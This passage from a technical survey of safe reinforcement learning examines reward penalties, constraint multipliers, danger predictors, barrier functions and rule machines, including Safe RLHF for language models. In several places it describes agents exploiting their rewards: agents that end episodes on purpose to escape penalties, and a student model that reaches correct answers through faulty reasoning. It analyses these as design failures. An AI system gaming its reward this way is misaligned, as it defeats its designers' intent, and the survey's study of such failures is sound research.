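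The large penalty makes theoretical analysis difficult because it is infinite in the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead uses a bounded penalty, the difference between a score of the running total of costs before and after each step. When these penalties are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but the final score depends on how much cost the agent has accumulated. The penalty can therefore discourage violations in a way that one based on a score of the agent's position cannot.

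### Shaping weights that training learns

A multiplier is a single number that applies in every state, but *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) presents a method that learns a separate weight z(s, a) for each state and action. The designer supplies a shaping term f, and the agent learns from the reward r + z(s, a)f(s, a). An inner optimiser improves the policy under this reward, while an outer optimiser adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns as much of the original reward r as possible. If f is misleading, the outer optimiser can reduce z to zero or make it negative.

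This is useful when the designer trusts the task reward but not the hints. In safety problems, the designer often trusts the hints but not the task reward. If f is −1 for entering lava on the lava grid, the outer optimiser will choose a weight below the threshold of 4, effectively switching off the lava penalty, because any larger weight makes the agent take the detour and earn less task reward. To protect the agent, the designer has to include the cost or a limit in the outer objective.

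Ties between policies also cause difficulty. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the outer problem is well defined only if the inner problem has a single best policy, or if all its best policies score the same in the outer objective. At a lava weight of exactly 4, both routes earn 42 in shaped reward but their task rewards differ, so the outer problem is not well defined.

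*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) replaces the outer optimiser with a second agent that creates the shaping rewards and learns in which states to add them, so the designer doesn't have to supply f.

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) also uses two agents, but the second changes actions instead of rewards. The Task Agent proposes an action to maximise the task reward, and the Safety Agent either lets it through or substitutes its own. The Safety Agent aims only to minimise the sum of the safety costs and a fixed penalty for each intervention. It therefore learns to intervene only where this is expected to reduce the safety costs by more than the penalty.

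Suppose the Task Agent on the lava grid always tries to walk straight through the lava, and the Safety Agent needs two interventions to steer it up to the top row. If the penalty for entering lava is 1, intervening is worthwhile only when the penalty for each intervention is below 0.5, ignoring discounting. The designer therefore still sets by hand a number that determines how much harm the system allows, although that number is no longer weighed against the task reward.

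Mguni and colleagues prove that their learning method converges and report better results than leading algorithms on two simple benchmarks, Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake. The Safety Agent can also supervise a policy someone else has trained. It does not need a list of unsafe states in advance, but it must learn from a cost signal before it can intervene reliably.

### Limits in language-model training

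Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because each answer gets a single score, the people comparing answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. The language model then learns to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit, with an extra penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Training alternates between updating the language model and using a moving average of recent costs to update the multiplier that weights the cost.

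*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the method to models that process images as well as text, and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ

Here α is a step size and J is the estimated cost relative to the limit. The update keeps the multiplier λ above zero but changes it slowly when it is small. With α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, one update raises λ by about 5 per cent when λ is 1, but by only 0.5 per cent when λ is 0.1.

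A model can meet an average limit while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. Several later methods use stricter conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the limit holds, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

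In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply a worst-case limit to a different problem, training a small "student" model to solve mathematics problems with guidance from a larger "teacher". A student rewarded only for correct final answers can learn to reach them through faulty reasoning, so they limit how far it departs from the teacher rather than how much harm it causes.

Each word or word fragment the student writes has a cost of −ln p, where p is the probability the teacher gives it. The average cost so far must stay below d at every point in the answer. With d = −ln(1/4), or about 1.39, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities must stay above one quarter. Once an answer breaks the limit, the student receives a fixed penalty of −n instead of the task reward. *Safe RLHF* uses a multiplier, but Zimmer and colleagues do not, because they consider multiplier methods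 too unstable and resource-intensive for large language models.

Suppose an answer has 100 fragments, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million and each of the others a probability of 0.9. The average cost of the whole answer is 0.24, so a limit on that average would allow it. If the unlikely fragment comes fifth, the average at that point is 2.85 and the answer breaks the worst-case limit. If it comes fiftieth, the average is 0.38 and the answer passes. The rule therefore still lets earlier text make up for a late error, although later text can't make up for an early one. In the paper's bound, the largest permitted cost of a single fragment likewise grows with its position.

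The researchers tested three combinations of student, teacher and problem set. On one set of school mathematics problems, the student with the worst-case limit answered 76.1 per cent correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for a student trained only on final answers. The first student's answers stayed close enough to the teacher in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the second. An automated judge, which the researchers checked on a small sample, also rated the first student's reasoning as valid slightly more often (65.8 against 64.4 per cent).

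In theory, the best policy never breaks the limit as the penalty n grows without bound. Almost all answers complied with the limit in training. Zimmer and colleagues report that on new problems compliance fell to around 80 per cent, and was 57 per cent in the setting with a Llama model.

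## Penalties from a learned predictor of danger

A multiplier changes how much a cost counts, but in most tasks the cost is zero until the agent enters an unsafe state. Even a large enough penalty at that point can fail, because the agent learns from it too slowly or later forgets what it learned. Several methods therefore train a second model, a *danger predictor*, to estimate the likelihood or cost of future unsafe states from the present state. The agent then receives a penalty for approaching danger as well as for reaching it.

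### Late warnings and forgotten disasters

In Q-learning, the first collision lowers the estimated value of only the last move before impact, and later updates spread the penalty back one step at a time. If a car needs two seconds to stop and makes ten decisions a second, the penalty has to spread back 20 steps before the car brakes early enough. Replaying stored moves speeds this up, but the car may collide many more times in the meantime.

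Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second problem, which affects agents that use neural networks. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of action values in Q-learning with a network. Once such an agent learns to avoid disasters, its new experience contains very few of them. Each update still changes weights that the network also uses to estimate action values in dangerous states, and few examples remain to correct those estimates. The policy can then drift back towards the disaster, and the agent has to learn to avoid it again.

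If a million stored steps include 10 disasters and each update uses 32 steps chosen at random, only about one update in 3,100 includes a disaster. If the program stores only recent steps, they may include no disasters. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it appears in the training data just as rarely. An agent with a separate table entry for each state avoids this problem, but such tables are impractical for camera images or continuous speeds.

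### Intrinsic fear

The remedy from Lipton and colleagues, *intrinsic fear*, requires a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, such as an impact sensor on a car. It does not require a list of danger states or a model of how the world moves. Training adds these steps to an ordinary DQN:

1. When the detector reports a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*. If the episode was shorter than k, all its states go into the danger buffer.
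2. After every move, the program trains a classifier, the danger model, on a small batch. Half the batch comes from the danger buffer with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer with the label 0.
3. The program subtracts the danger model's output d(s′), multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the target for the action values.
4. The fear factor rises in a straight line from zero to its full value, which limits the effect of the danger model's early mistakes.

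With a discount factor γ, the changed learning target is:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λd(s′)

If a move ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. If the fear factor λ rises steadily to its full value of 40 over 1,000 moves, it is 10 at move 250, and the penalty for a predicted danger of 0.5 is then 5. The published listing applies this gradual increase only to moves that end the episode, although the text describes it as applying to the whole penalty.

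A single disaster labels the k states before it as dangerous, so the danger signal does not have to propagate back one step at a time. The danger buffer also supplies half of every batch, however rare disasters become, which protects the danger model from forgetting. Unlike potential-based shaping, intrinsic fear never offsets the penalty with a reward when the agent leaves the danger zone, so it can change which policy is best.

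The danger model's output looks like a probability, but training on equal batches makes it much too high when danger is rare. If one stored state in a hundred is a danger state, equal batches multiply the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a true danger of 1 per cent receives an output of 0.5. With λ = 40, the penalty for entering that state is 20, whereas the true probability would give a penalty of 0.4. A designer could convert the outputs back into probabilities. Alternatively, the designer could treat them as scores and choose λ to suit, but λ would then mean different things in different tasks.

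### How much reward the fear can cost

A 2018 revision of the paper adds a theorem that bounds the loss in task reward. If the best policy for the task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then the best policy under intrinsic fear earns on average at most λε less task reward per step.

Intrinsic fear penalizes the best task policy by at most λ per step in the danger zone, which lowers its average score by at most λε. The best policy under intrinsic fear scores at least as well, and its task reward is at least its score because the penalties are never negative. Its average task reward is therefore at most λε below that of the best task policy.

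The guarantee can be weak. In a task with rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 40 and ε = 0.01 permit a loss of 0.4 per step, or 40 per cent of the reward range. With λ = 0.5, the permitted loss is only 0.005. The theorem also does not limit the number of catastrophes.

The argument also assumes that the danger model outputs zero outside the danger zone. For a real classifier, the bound must use the average output along the best policy's path in place of ε. If that average is 0.05 and λ is 40, the bound is 2, which is more than any policy could lose.

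### Results from toy problems to Atari

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to expose the forgetting problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it is highest just before the right edge. The episode stops if the player falls off either end. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

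The plain DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold. With further training, it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right, and its rate of falls leveled off. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent trained with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Plain DQNs typically suffered 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With intrinsic fear and a short radius, some agents had only a few hundred catastrophes before surviving for millions of steps, but others failed. In the failed runs, the danger model's output exceeded 0.5 for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In more successful runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. The researchers therefore raised the radius to 20, after which agents with intrinsic fear clearly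 outperformed the plain ones.

In the experiments on three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the radius was 5, and the fear factor was 0.5. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the plain DQN but had about the same catastrophe rate. These agents lost fewer lives early on and later accepted more losses in exchange for points. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear also improved on the plain DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN scored zero over a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

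Expected SARSA, which learns the value of its own current policy, had the same trouble on the toy problems, so the failures were not specific to Q-learning. Sampling past failures more often did not improve on the plain DQN. After a catastrophe, the plain DQN only stopped earning reward, while the agent with intrinsic fear also received a penalty of λ. Comparing them therefore does not separate the effect of an earlier warning from that of a larger penalty at the end.

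These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still subtract predicted danger from the learning signal. They mostly drop the fixed radius and learn the predictor as a value function for failure or cost instead of reward.

### Scaling the reward by predicted failure

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* presents one such method, SORL. Its safety critic Q_safe(s, a) equals 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere equals a discount factor times the expected value at the next step. With a discount of 0.9, a failure that is certain in ten steps counts as about 0.35. The critic lies between 0 and 1, and SORL uses it to multiply the task reward r:

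- (1 − λQ_safe) r, if r is zero or positive
- λQ_safe r, if r is negative
- −C, if the move leads to an unsafe state

With λ = 1 and a predicted danger of 0.2, a reward of 10 becomes 8 and a reward of −10 becomes −2. The first change makes risky gains less attractive, but the second means that negative rewards disappear where the predicted danger is zero. On the lava grid, the −1 per step would vanish far from the lava, leaving only discounting to make the agent hurry. Similarly, a robot penalized for wasting energy could waste it without penalty wherever it was safe.

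SORL sets C using the inequality from Thomas and colleagues. It sets λ by a similar comparison, using Δ, the worst return from staying safe minus the best return from an unsafe action. The paper proves that every safe action is better than every unsafe one when Δ is above zero, assuming that violations are deterministic and the critic is exactly right. During training, the program measures the range of rewards and adjusts λ to keep Δ near a level that the designer still has to tune by hand.

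The researchers tested SORL on seven simulated robot tasks. Four limited the speed of running robots, two required movement in a circle within a narrow safe region, and one had a robot hand turn an egg without pressing harder than 20 newtons. Any violation ended the episode. The baselines were a standard Lagrangian method, RCPO, a risk-sensitive method, two methods that use a safety critic to reject or replace actions, and a soft actor-critic agent that received the penalty −C without a predictor. This last baseline separates the effect of the predictor from the effect of the penalty, which the intrinsic fear experiments did not do.

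SORL had the highest return and the lowest failure rate in two tasks. In three others, it failed less often than the baselines with comparable returns, and in the remaining two it had higher returns and nearly the lowest failure rate. No single level of caution suited all the robots. On the Walker2D task, a more aggressive setting led to higher returns and fewer violations, while the four-legged Ant needed a more cautious one.

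### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

The Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO) method, which Zhang and Guo (2025) present in *Safety Modulation*, allows some cost but tries to keep it under a limit d. Its critic predicts the total discounted cost still to come. The program adds this to the cost already recorded in the episode to get an expected total n, and multiplies the reward by:

f = [b^d / (b^d − 1)] × (1 − b^(n − d))

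In the main experiments, b was 3 and d was 25, which gives these weights:

| Expected total cost n | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 30 | −242 |

The agent keeps almost its full reward until the expected total is within a few units of the limit. Beyond the limit the weight is negative, so a positive reward becomes a rapidly growing penalty and a negative reward becomes a bonus. At n = 27 the weight is −8, so a reward of −1 becomes +8. This can happen in practice. *SB-TRPO* describes how a robot in the Goal tasks of Safety-Gymnasium receives negative reward when it moves away from its goal. Over the limit, SMPO would reward the robot for moving away, whether or not that direction was safer.

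Zhang and Guo compared SMPO with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CPQ and ordinary PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used six Safety Gym tasks and three runs per result. SMPO kept the average cost close to 25 and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPQ on all six tasks. PPO and CPO earned more reward than SMPO on some tasks, but both went far over the cost limit. A larger b controlled the cost more tightly but slightly lowered the reward.

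The critic is unreliable early in training, and its overestimates of danger could keep the agent from exploring usefully. SMPO therefore starts with a limit of 50 and lowers it to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. On the harder Point task, a version with a fixed limit got much less reward and varied more between runs.

SMPO also adds a term to the critic's training that favours low predictions. With the published settings, each update moves the prediction towards the target divided by 1.1. Because the target contains the critic's own next prediction, the division compounds. A cost 20 steps ahead should have a weight of 0.82 after discounting, but its weight is only about 0.11. The term reduced variation between runs, and removing it slowed learning, but it makes the critic underestimate distant costs. A designer who uses the term accepts some missed dangers in return for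 fewer false alarms.

### Correcting the predictor's scale with measured cost

Neither method checks whether its penalties are strong enough to bring the cost to the required level. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) combines a danger predictor with the multiplier rule from the previous section. The predictor V estimates the discounted probability of the next cost. The reward becomes r − βλV(s′), where β is fixed and λ is the multiplier.

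If the predictor gives half the correct value for every state, the agent takes too many risks, the measured cost stays high, and the multiplier λ rises to compensate. Changing λ cannot correct a predictor that ranks states in the wrong order, because λ scales every output by the same amount.

V also combines probability and timing in one number. With a discount of 0.9, a certain cost ten steps ahead and a 35 per cent chance of an immediate cost give about the same value. V predicts only the first cost, but the agent is penalised at every step, so the penalties still add up over long exposure. Simsir and colleagues prove that the accumulated penalty is at least the discounted number of future costly steps and at most a fixed multiple of that number. With discounts of 0.9 for danger and 0.99 for reward, the multiple is 11.

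They tested the method on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25, and compared it with five other safe learning methods and a version without the penalty. They report competitive returns overall and substantially fewer violations on several tasks. The version without the penalty earned high returns but generally had severe violations.

### Fear from stored examples

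All these predictors need the environment to report a failure or a cost. Some environments only end the episode. In the Miniworld Sidewalk task, the agent sees through a camera and has to follow a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode with no penalty, and the agent receives a reward only at the goal.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave the agent a memory network trained beforehand on 38 three-action sequences that approached the road and 38 that did not. During training, the network compares the agent's latest three images with the stored sequences and subtracts from the reward when their resemblance to the dangerous ones passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold extends the penalty to looser resemblances.

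The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each lasting at most 150 steps. The single-image agent compared one image at a time instead of a sequence.

| Agent | Episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-image fear | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequence fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequence fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
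| Sequence fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold makes the agent avoidant and a high one makes it take risks. The results partly support this. Agents with a threshold of 0.95 had shorter episodes and the highest single reward, but the longest episodes came from the middle threshold, not the lowest. The difference of about 7 steps between the middle and lowest thresholds is smaller than the variation between runs, but the drop of more than 20 steps at 0.95 is much larger. At 0.95, the agent survived for slightly less time than PPO without fear.

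The evidence that the method solves the task is much weaker. Its average reward never exceeded 0.001, whereas an earlier method with access to an optimal policy achieved 0.769. The agent showed some avoidance of the road but very rarely walked to the goal.

### False alarms and missed dangers

False alarms gave the single-image agent a small penalty almost all the time. Ending the episode stopped the penalties, so the agent walked into the road sooner than one trained without them.

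Intrinsic fear could produce the same result. Suppose the danger model outputs 0.05 everywhere, λ is 40, task rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99. Each step then gives a reward of at most 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1, so surviving forever gives a return of at most −100. A catastrophe brings a single penalty of 40, so the best policy is to cause one immediately.

False alarms in a few places can also be dangerous, because they can drive the agent from a safe route to an unsafe one. On the lava grid, a perfect predictor that penalises only the lava cell, with λ = 10, lowers the return of the straight walk from 46 to 36, so the agent takes the detour, which returns 42. If the predictor also wrongly outputs 0.3 in each of the five top-row cells, the detour's return falls to 27 and the agent walks through the lava.

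When the predictor misses a danger, the resulting accident gives it new examples to learn from. False alarms are not corrected this way, because an agent that avoids a harmless area collects no evidence that it is harmless. Over a long training run, the remaining errors may therefore lean towards excessive caution. A low cost also does not prove that the predictor is good. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several competing methods often kept costs low by staying in safe but unproductive areas and not finishing the task.

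A predictor's errors also change as the agent improves. An agent beside the lava may fall in half the time early in training, but hardly ever once it is skilled. Intrinsic fear keeps danger examples from all of training, so it can still penalise a skilled agent for its early accidents. The critics in SORL and SMPO instead estimate the risk under the current policy. As the agent becomes careful, their predictions fall and the penalty weakens, so the agent can move closer to danger again.

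These critics are also neural networks and can forget disasters in the same way as a DQN. SORL keeps a separate buffer of unsafe moves and continues to train its critic on them. SMPO empties its buffer at the start of every epoch, so it has no comparable protection.

The 2018 revision by Lipton and colleagues includes a bound on the harm from prediction errors, with an extra term for changes in the policy. If the predictor's average error is 1 per cent on the states the old policy visited, and the new policy spends a tenth of its time in states the old one never reached, the average error can rise to about 11 per cent. The predictor is therefore least reliable after large policy updates, when the agent enters unfamiliar states.

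One response is to treat unfamiliarity as dangerous. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define fear as a weighted average of the predicted probability of a violation and the uncertainty of several models. Their program subtracts a multiple of this fear from the estimated value of the next action. It also hands control to an expert when fear passes a threshold, and lowers the threshold when recent events were hard to predict. They report fewer safety violations, with task performance similar to strong baselines, in simulated driving and tests with a real mobile robot.

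However, their measure of uncertainty can stay low when the models are each confident but disagree, because it averages the spread that each model predicts for its own forecast. Such disagreement is often the clearest sign that the car is somewhere new.

The right weight for a predictor's penalty also varies with the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), every tested weight for a learned penalty critic worked in the pendulum and energy system tasks. A quadrotor needed a high weight, while a navigation task with an obstacle between start and goal learned best with a low one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses its predictor to make the smallest change that makes a proposed action safe. This removes the need to weigh danger against reward, but if the predictor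 misses a danger, the harmful action still goes through.

A danger predictor doesn't help if disasters come without warning. Lipton and colleagues note that their method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the danger zone would then include every state.

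## Penalties from distances, written rules and language models

A learned danger predictor needs examples of failure before its warnings are useful. Designers do not have to wait for these examples if they can already measure the distance to a hazard, write down a safety rule or describe the danger to a language model. Each of these can provide a penalty from the first step of training, but any error in the designer's knowledge will carry over into the penalty.

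### Barrier functions

Control engineers use a *barrier function* h(s), which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. A system that starts in the safe region stays there if it always satisfies this condition, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and k is a positive constant:

ḣ + kh ≥ 0

Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its fall has to slow down.

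Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, add the left-hand side of this condition to the reward:

r′ = r + ḣ + kh

The program estimates ḣ from two successive states, so the designer doesn't need a model of how the robot moves.

Suppose a robot's joint has to stay between the angles −1 and 1. With h = 1 − s² and k = 1, the amount added to the reward is −2sv + 1 − s², where s is the joint's angle and v is its velocity. At an angle of 0.9, this amount is −0.71 if the joint is turning outwards at a speed of 0.5, and 1.09 if it is turning inwards at the same speed. A penalty that depended only on the angle would be the same for both movements.

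The first added term, ḣ, is roughly the change in h divided by the length of a time step, so without discounting it has the form of potential-based shaping. The second, kh, rewards the agent at every step for keeping the joint near the middle of its range, so it can change which policy is best.

The researchers also propose an exponential barrier. For the same joint, with a steepness of 5, it is 1 − e^(5(s − 1)) − e^(−5(s + 1)).

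| Angle | Quadratic barrier | Exponential barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | −1.72 |

The exponential version lets the joint move more freely within its limits and penalizes it more heavily outside them. But if the steepness is below about 0.69, the function is negative at every angle, so it penalizes even a perfectly centred joint.

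The safety condition has to hold at every moment, but the agent maximizes total reward. Two steps with a joint in the middle of its range can offset one step at an angle of 1.5, where h is −1.25. For robots with many joints, the program adds up the barrier values, so one joint can exceed its limit while the sum stays positive. Nilaksh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee safety or make training safe.

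The experiments used the pole-balancing task CartPole and simulated walking robots. On CartPole, agents trained with the quadratic barrier used 59 per cent as much energy to steady the pole as those trained with the ordinary reward, and agents trained with the exponential barrier used 79 per cent. On the two-legged Humanoid, the exponential barrier cut the energy needed for a given kinetic energy to about 49 per cent of the amount needed with the ordinary reward, and the agent learned 1.56 times as fast. With the quadratic barrier, it learned at least as fast as with the ordinary reward. The four-legged Ant also learned faster and used less energy.

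The researchers then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The exponential barrier reduced energy use to 78 per cent in simulation. On the real robot, a policy trained with the ordinary reward for 5,000 episodes moved unsteadily and fell once, whereas a policy trained with the barrier for 2,500 episodes followed its commands without falling.

These results are good for efficiency but provide less evidence about safety. The main measures were speed, energy and smoothness, not how often a joint exceeded its limits, and the real-robot comparison covers only sample runs. The ordinary reward for the walking robots, as the paper gives it, also had no energy term, so a simple energy penalty might have produced some of the same savings. The designer still has to choose the barrier's scale and steepness, which the researchers found by grid search.

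### A margin around hidden pillars

An *artificial potential field* surrounds an obstacle with a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) compared such a field with a larger penalty for collisions.

A simulated Franka Panda robot arm had to move its hand to a goal past two vertical pillars. The agent observed the position and speed of its hand and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. It could still learn roughly where they were, because they stood in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm. Their radius was 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

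The basic reward penalized distance from the goal, subtracted 0.05 per step and subtracted 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The pillars were not solid, so the hand could pass through them and still reach the goal. The field subtracted a further 1.5Φ, where each pillar contributed the following amount at a clearance of c millimetres from its surface:

Φ = ((80 − c)/80)²

This applies to clearances between 0 and 80 mm. Φ is 1 inside a pillar and 0 beyond 80 mm. The field therefore penalizes the agent by 1.5 per step at the surface, 0.375 at 40 mm and about 0.09 at 60 mm.

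The next table gives the smallest clearance at the training radius and the share of episodes in which the hand reached the goal without a collision.

| Reward | Runs | Clearance | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
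| Collision penalty 0.2 and field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the field, a step inside a pillar incurred a total penalty of about 1.7, much less than the penalties of 5 and 10 in other runs, so the field can't have worked simply by penalising collisions more heavily. All 30 runs with the field had a safe success rate of at least 50 per cent at the largest radius, compared with one of the ten runs with a penalty of 5 and two of the ten with a penalty of 10.

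A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar. A path 10 mm from the surface and a path 50 mm away both avoid it, so the agent prefers the shorter one. A larger penalty gives the agent a reason to allow for the pillars' drift and its own random movements. At the training radius, a penalty of 10 lowered the collision rate from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. But the drift never exceeds 15 mm, which probably explains why the agent left only a small margin around the pillars even with this penalty. The result is consistent with the penalty theorem from Massiani and colleagues, which covers the dangers present in training but not wider pillars.

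Even when a penalty covers the right area, its size still matters. Hao varied the field's weight in ten runs per setting. Halving the weight to 0.75 reduced the clearance to 25 mm and raised the share of episodes with a collision at the largest radius from 6 to 43 per cent. Doubling it to 3 increased the clearance to 68 mm and almost eliminated collisions, but three of the ten agents never learned to reach the goal. Narrowing the field from 80 to 40 mm had almost the same effect as halving its weight, so a designer who uses a field has to choose both its width and its weight.

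The agent couldn't see the pillars, so it followed the same path at every radius, and its average clearance fell from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm as the radius grew by 25 mm. The wider path was also about 19 per cent longer. Even at the training radius, agents with the field never collided but failed to reach the goal in 5.7 per cent of episodes.

An agent given the pillars' positions and sizes but not the field still collided in 83 per cent of episodes at the largest radius. The penalty was only 0.2 per step, so the agent may have lost less reward by passing through a pillar than by going around it, although Hao did not test this explanation. The field also helped with two other learning algorithms.

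The study covers one simulated task with pillars in nearly fixed positions. It checks only the robot's hand for collisions, not the rest of the arm. Hao tested only two larger penalties and did not compare the field with methods that limit a cost. The study also did not include a constant penalty covering the same 80 mm, so it doesn't separate the effect of where the penalty applies from that of its gradual slope.

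Solid obstacles could also change the result. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, agents without the field learned to collide every time. Almost every step gave a negative reward, so ending the episode early may have been the better option, as it was with lava on the example grid.

### A rule that depends on history

A penalty based only on distance cannot represent a rule such as "do not enter the lab after touching the sample". The robot may enter the lab before it touches the sample but not afterwards, so the penalty has to depend on what happened earlier as well as on where the robot is.

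A *finite-state machine* can keep track of this. It has a small number of states and a table that gives the next state after each event. The lab rule needs three states:

| Current state | Robot touches sample | Robot enters lab | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Violated | Contaminated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

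The machine starts each episode in "Clean". After every step, a program labels what happened, looks up the next state and subtracts a penalty if the machine has moved to "Violated". If the robot enters the lab, leaves, touches the sample and enters again, only the second entry incurs the penalty. To let the robot make itself safe by washing, the designer adds a "washes" column that returns the machine from "Contaminated" to "Clean".

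The agent also needs to know the machine's state. Suppose entering the lab earns 5, entering after touching the sample incurs a penalty of 10, and the robot has touched the sample before half of its visits. An agent that knows only its position finds that entering is worth 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average, so it has no basis for deciding whether to enter. If its observations include the machine's state, it learns that entering is worth 5 when the robot hasn't touched the sample and −5 when it has.

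The machine also depends on accurate labels. If a sensor misses one touch in ten, one in ten forbidden entries goes unpunished. The designer has to provide a way to detect each relevant event, but doesn't have to list every dangerous combination of position and history.

### Learned dense costs

The penalty in the lab example arrives only when the robot breaks the rule. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent earlier feedback by adding potential-based shaping to the cost. When the machine moves from state q to state q′, the new cost is:

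G(q′) + β[γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)]

G is the ordinary cost of a violation, β controls the strength of the extra feedback, and Φ scores how close each machine state is to a violation:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T₀)

T(q) is the average number of steps from state q to the next violation. The program estimates it from the agent's episodes. T₀ is a reference time, such as the length of an episode divided by the permitted number of violations. With 1,000 steps and 25 permitted violations, T₀ is 40.

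Suppose the robot in the lab example takes an average of 200 steps to reach a violation from "Clean" and 40 from "Contaminated". The scores are then about 0.03 and 0.5. With β = 1 and no discounting, touching the sample immediately lowers the reward by 0.47, and washing raises it by the same amount. Entering the lab while contaminated adds 0.5 to the ordinary penalty, because the score of "Violated" is 1.

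Quint and colleagues tested their approach on 12 Safety Gym tasks using a machine that tracked the distance to the nearest hazard in ten levels. Adding the dense cost increased return for the same amount of harm only when the cost had a small weight.

Including the machine's state in the agent's observations worked more reliably. An agent with this information had a lower total cost during training than one without it in 11 of the 12 tasks. By the end of training, its violations were lower in nine tasks and higher in three. The paper states that in six tasks the informed agent was at least as good on both return and cost, and strictly better on one of the two. The published figures support this when cost is measured over the whole of training, but only four tasks qualify when it is measured by violations at the end.

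The researchers also wrote rules for video games and simulated robots. One rule prohibited a running robot's joints from jerking back and forth. As the weight on this rule increased, violations fell from 81 to 17 per episode, while the reward first rose from 1,459 to 2,524 and then fell to 639. A moderate penalty thus improved both the robot's running and its compliance, but the largest penalty made it run much worse.

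The same machine can block forbidden actions instead of penalizing them. Before each action in the Atari games, the program checked whether it would cause a violation and, if so, substituted the agent's next best choice. This eliminated violations while the block was active. But Space Invaders agents trained with the block and then run without it broke a rule against repeated movements 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for ordinary agents. They may have had no reason to avoid forbidden actions because they had never experienced the consequences.

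### Why harmless shaping can still disrupt learning

The theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't cover how quickly or steadily an agent will find that policy. The mixed results with dense costs are therefore compatible with it. So are the results of the ablation study in *RECREG* (2026), which tested parts of a system separately and found that one automatic shaping scheme destabilised learning and another improved it.

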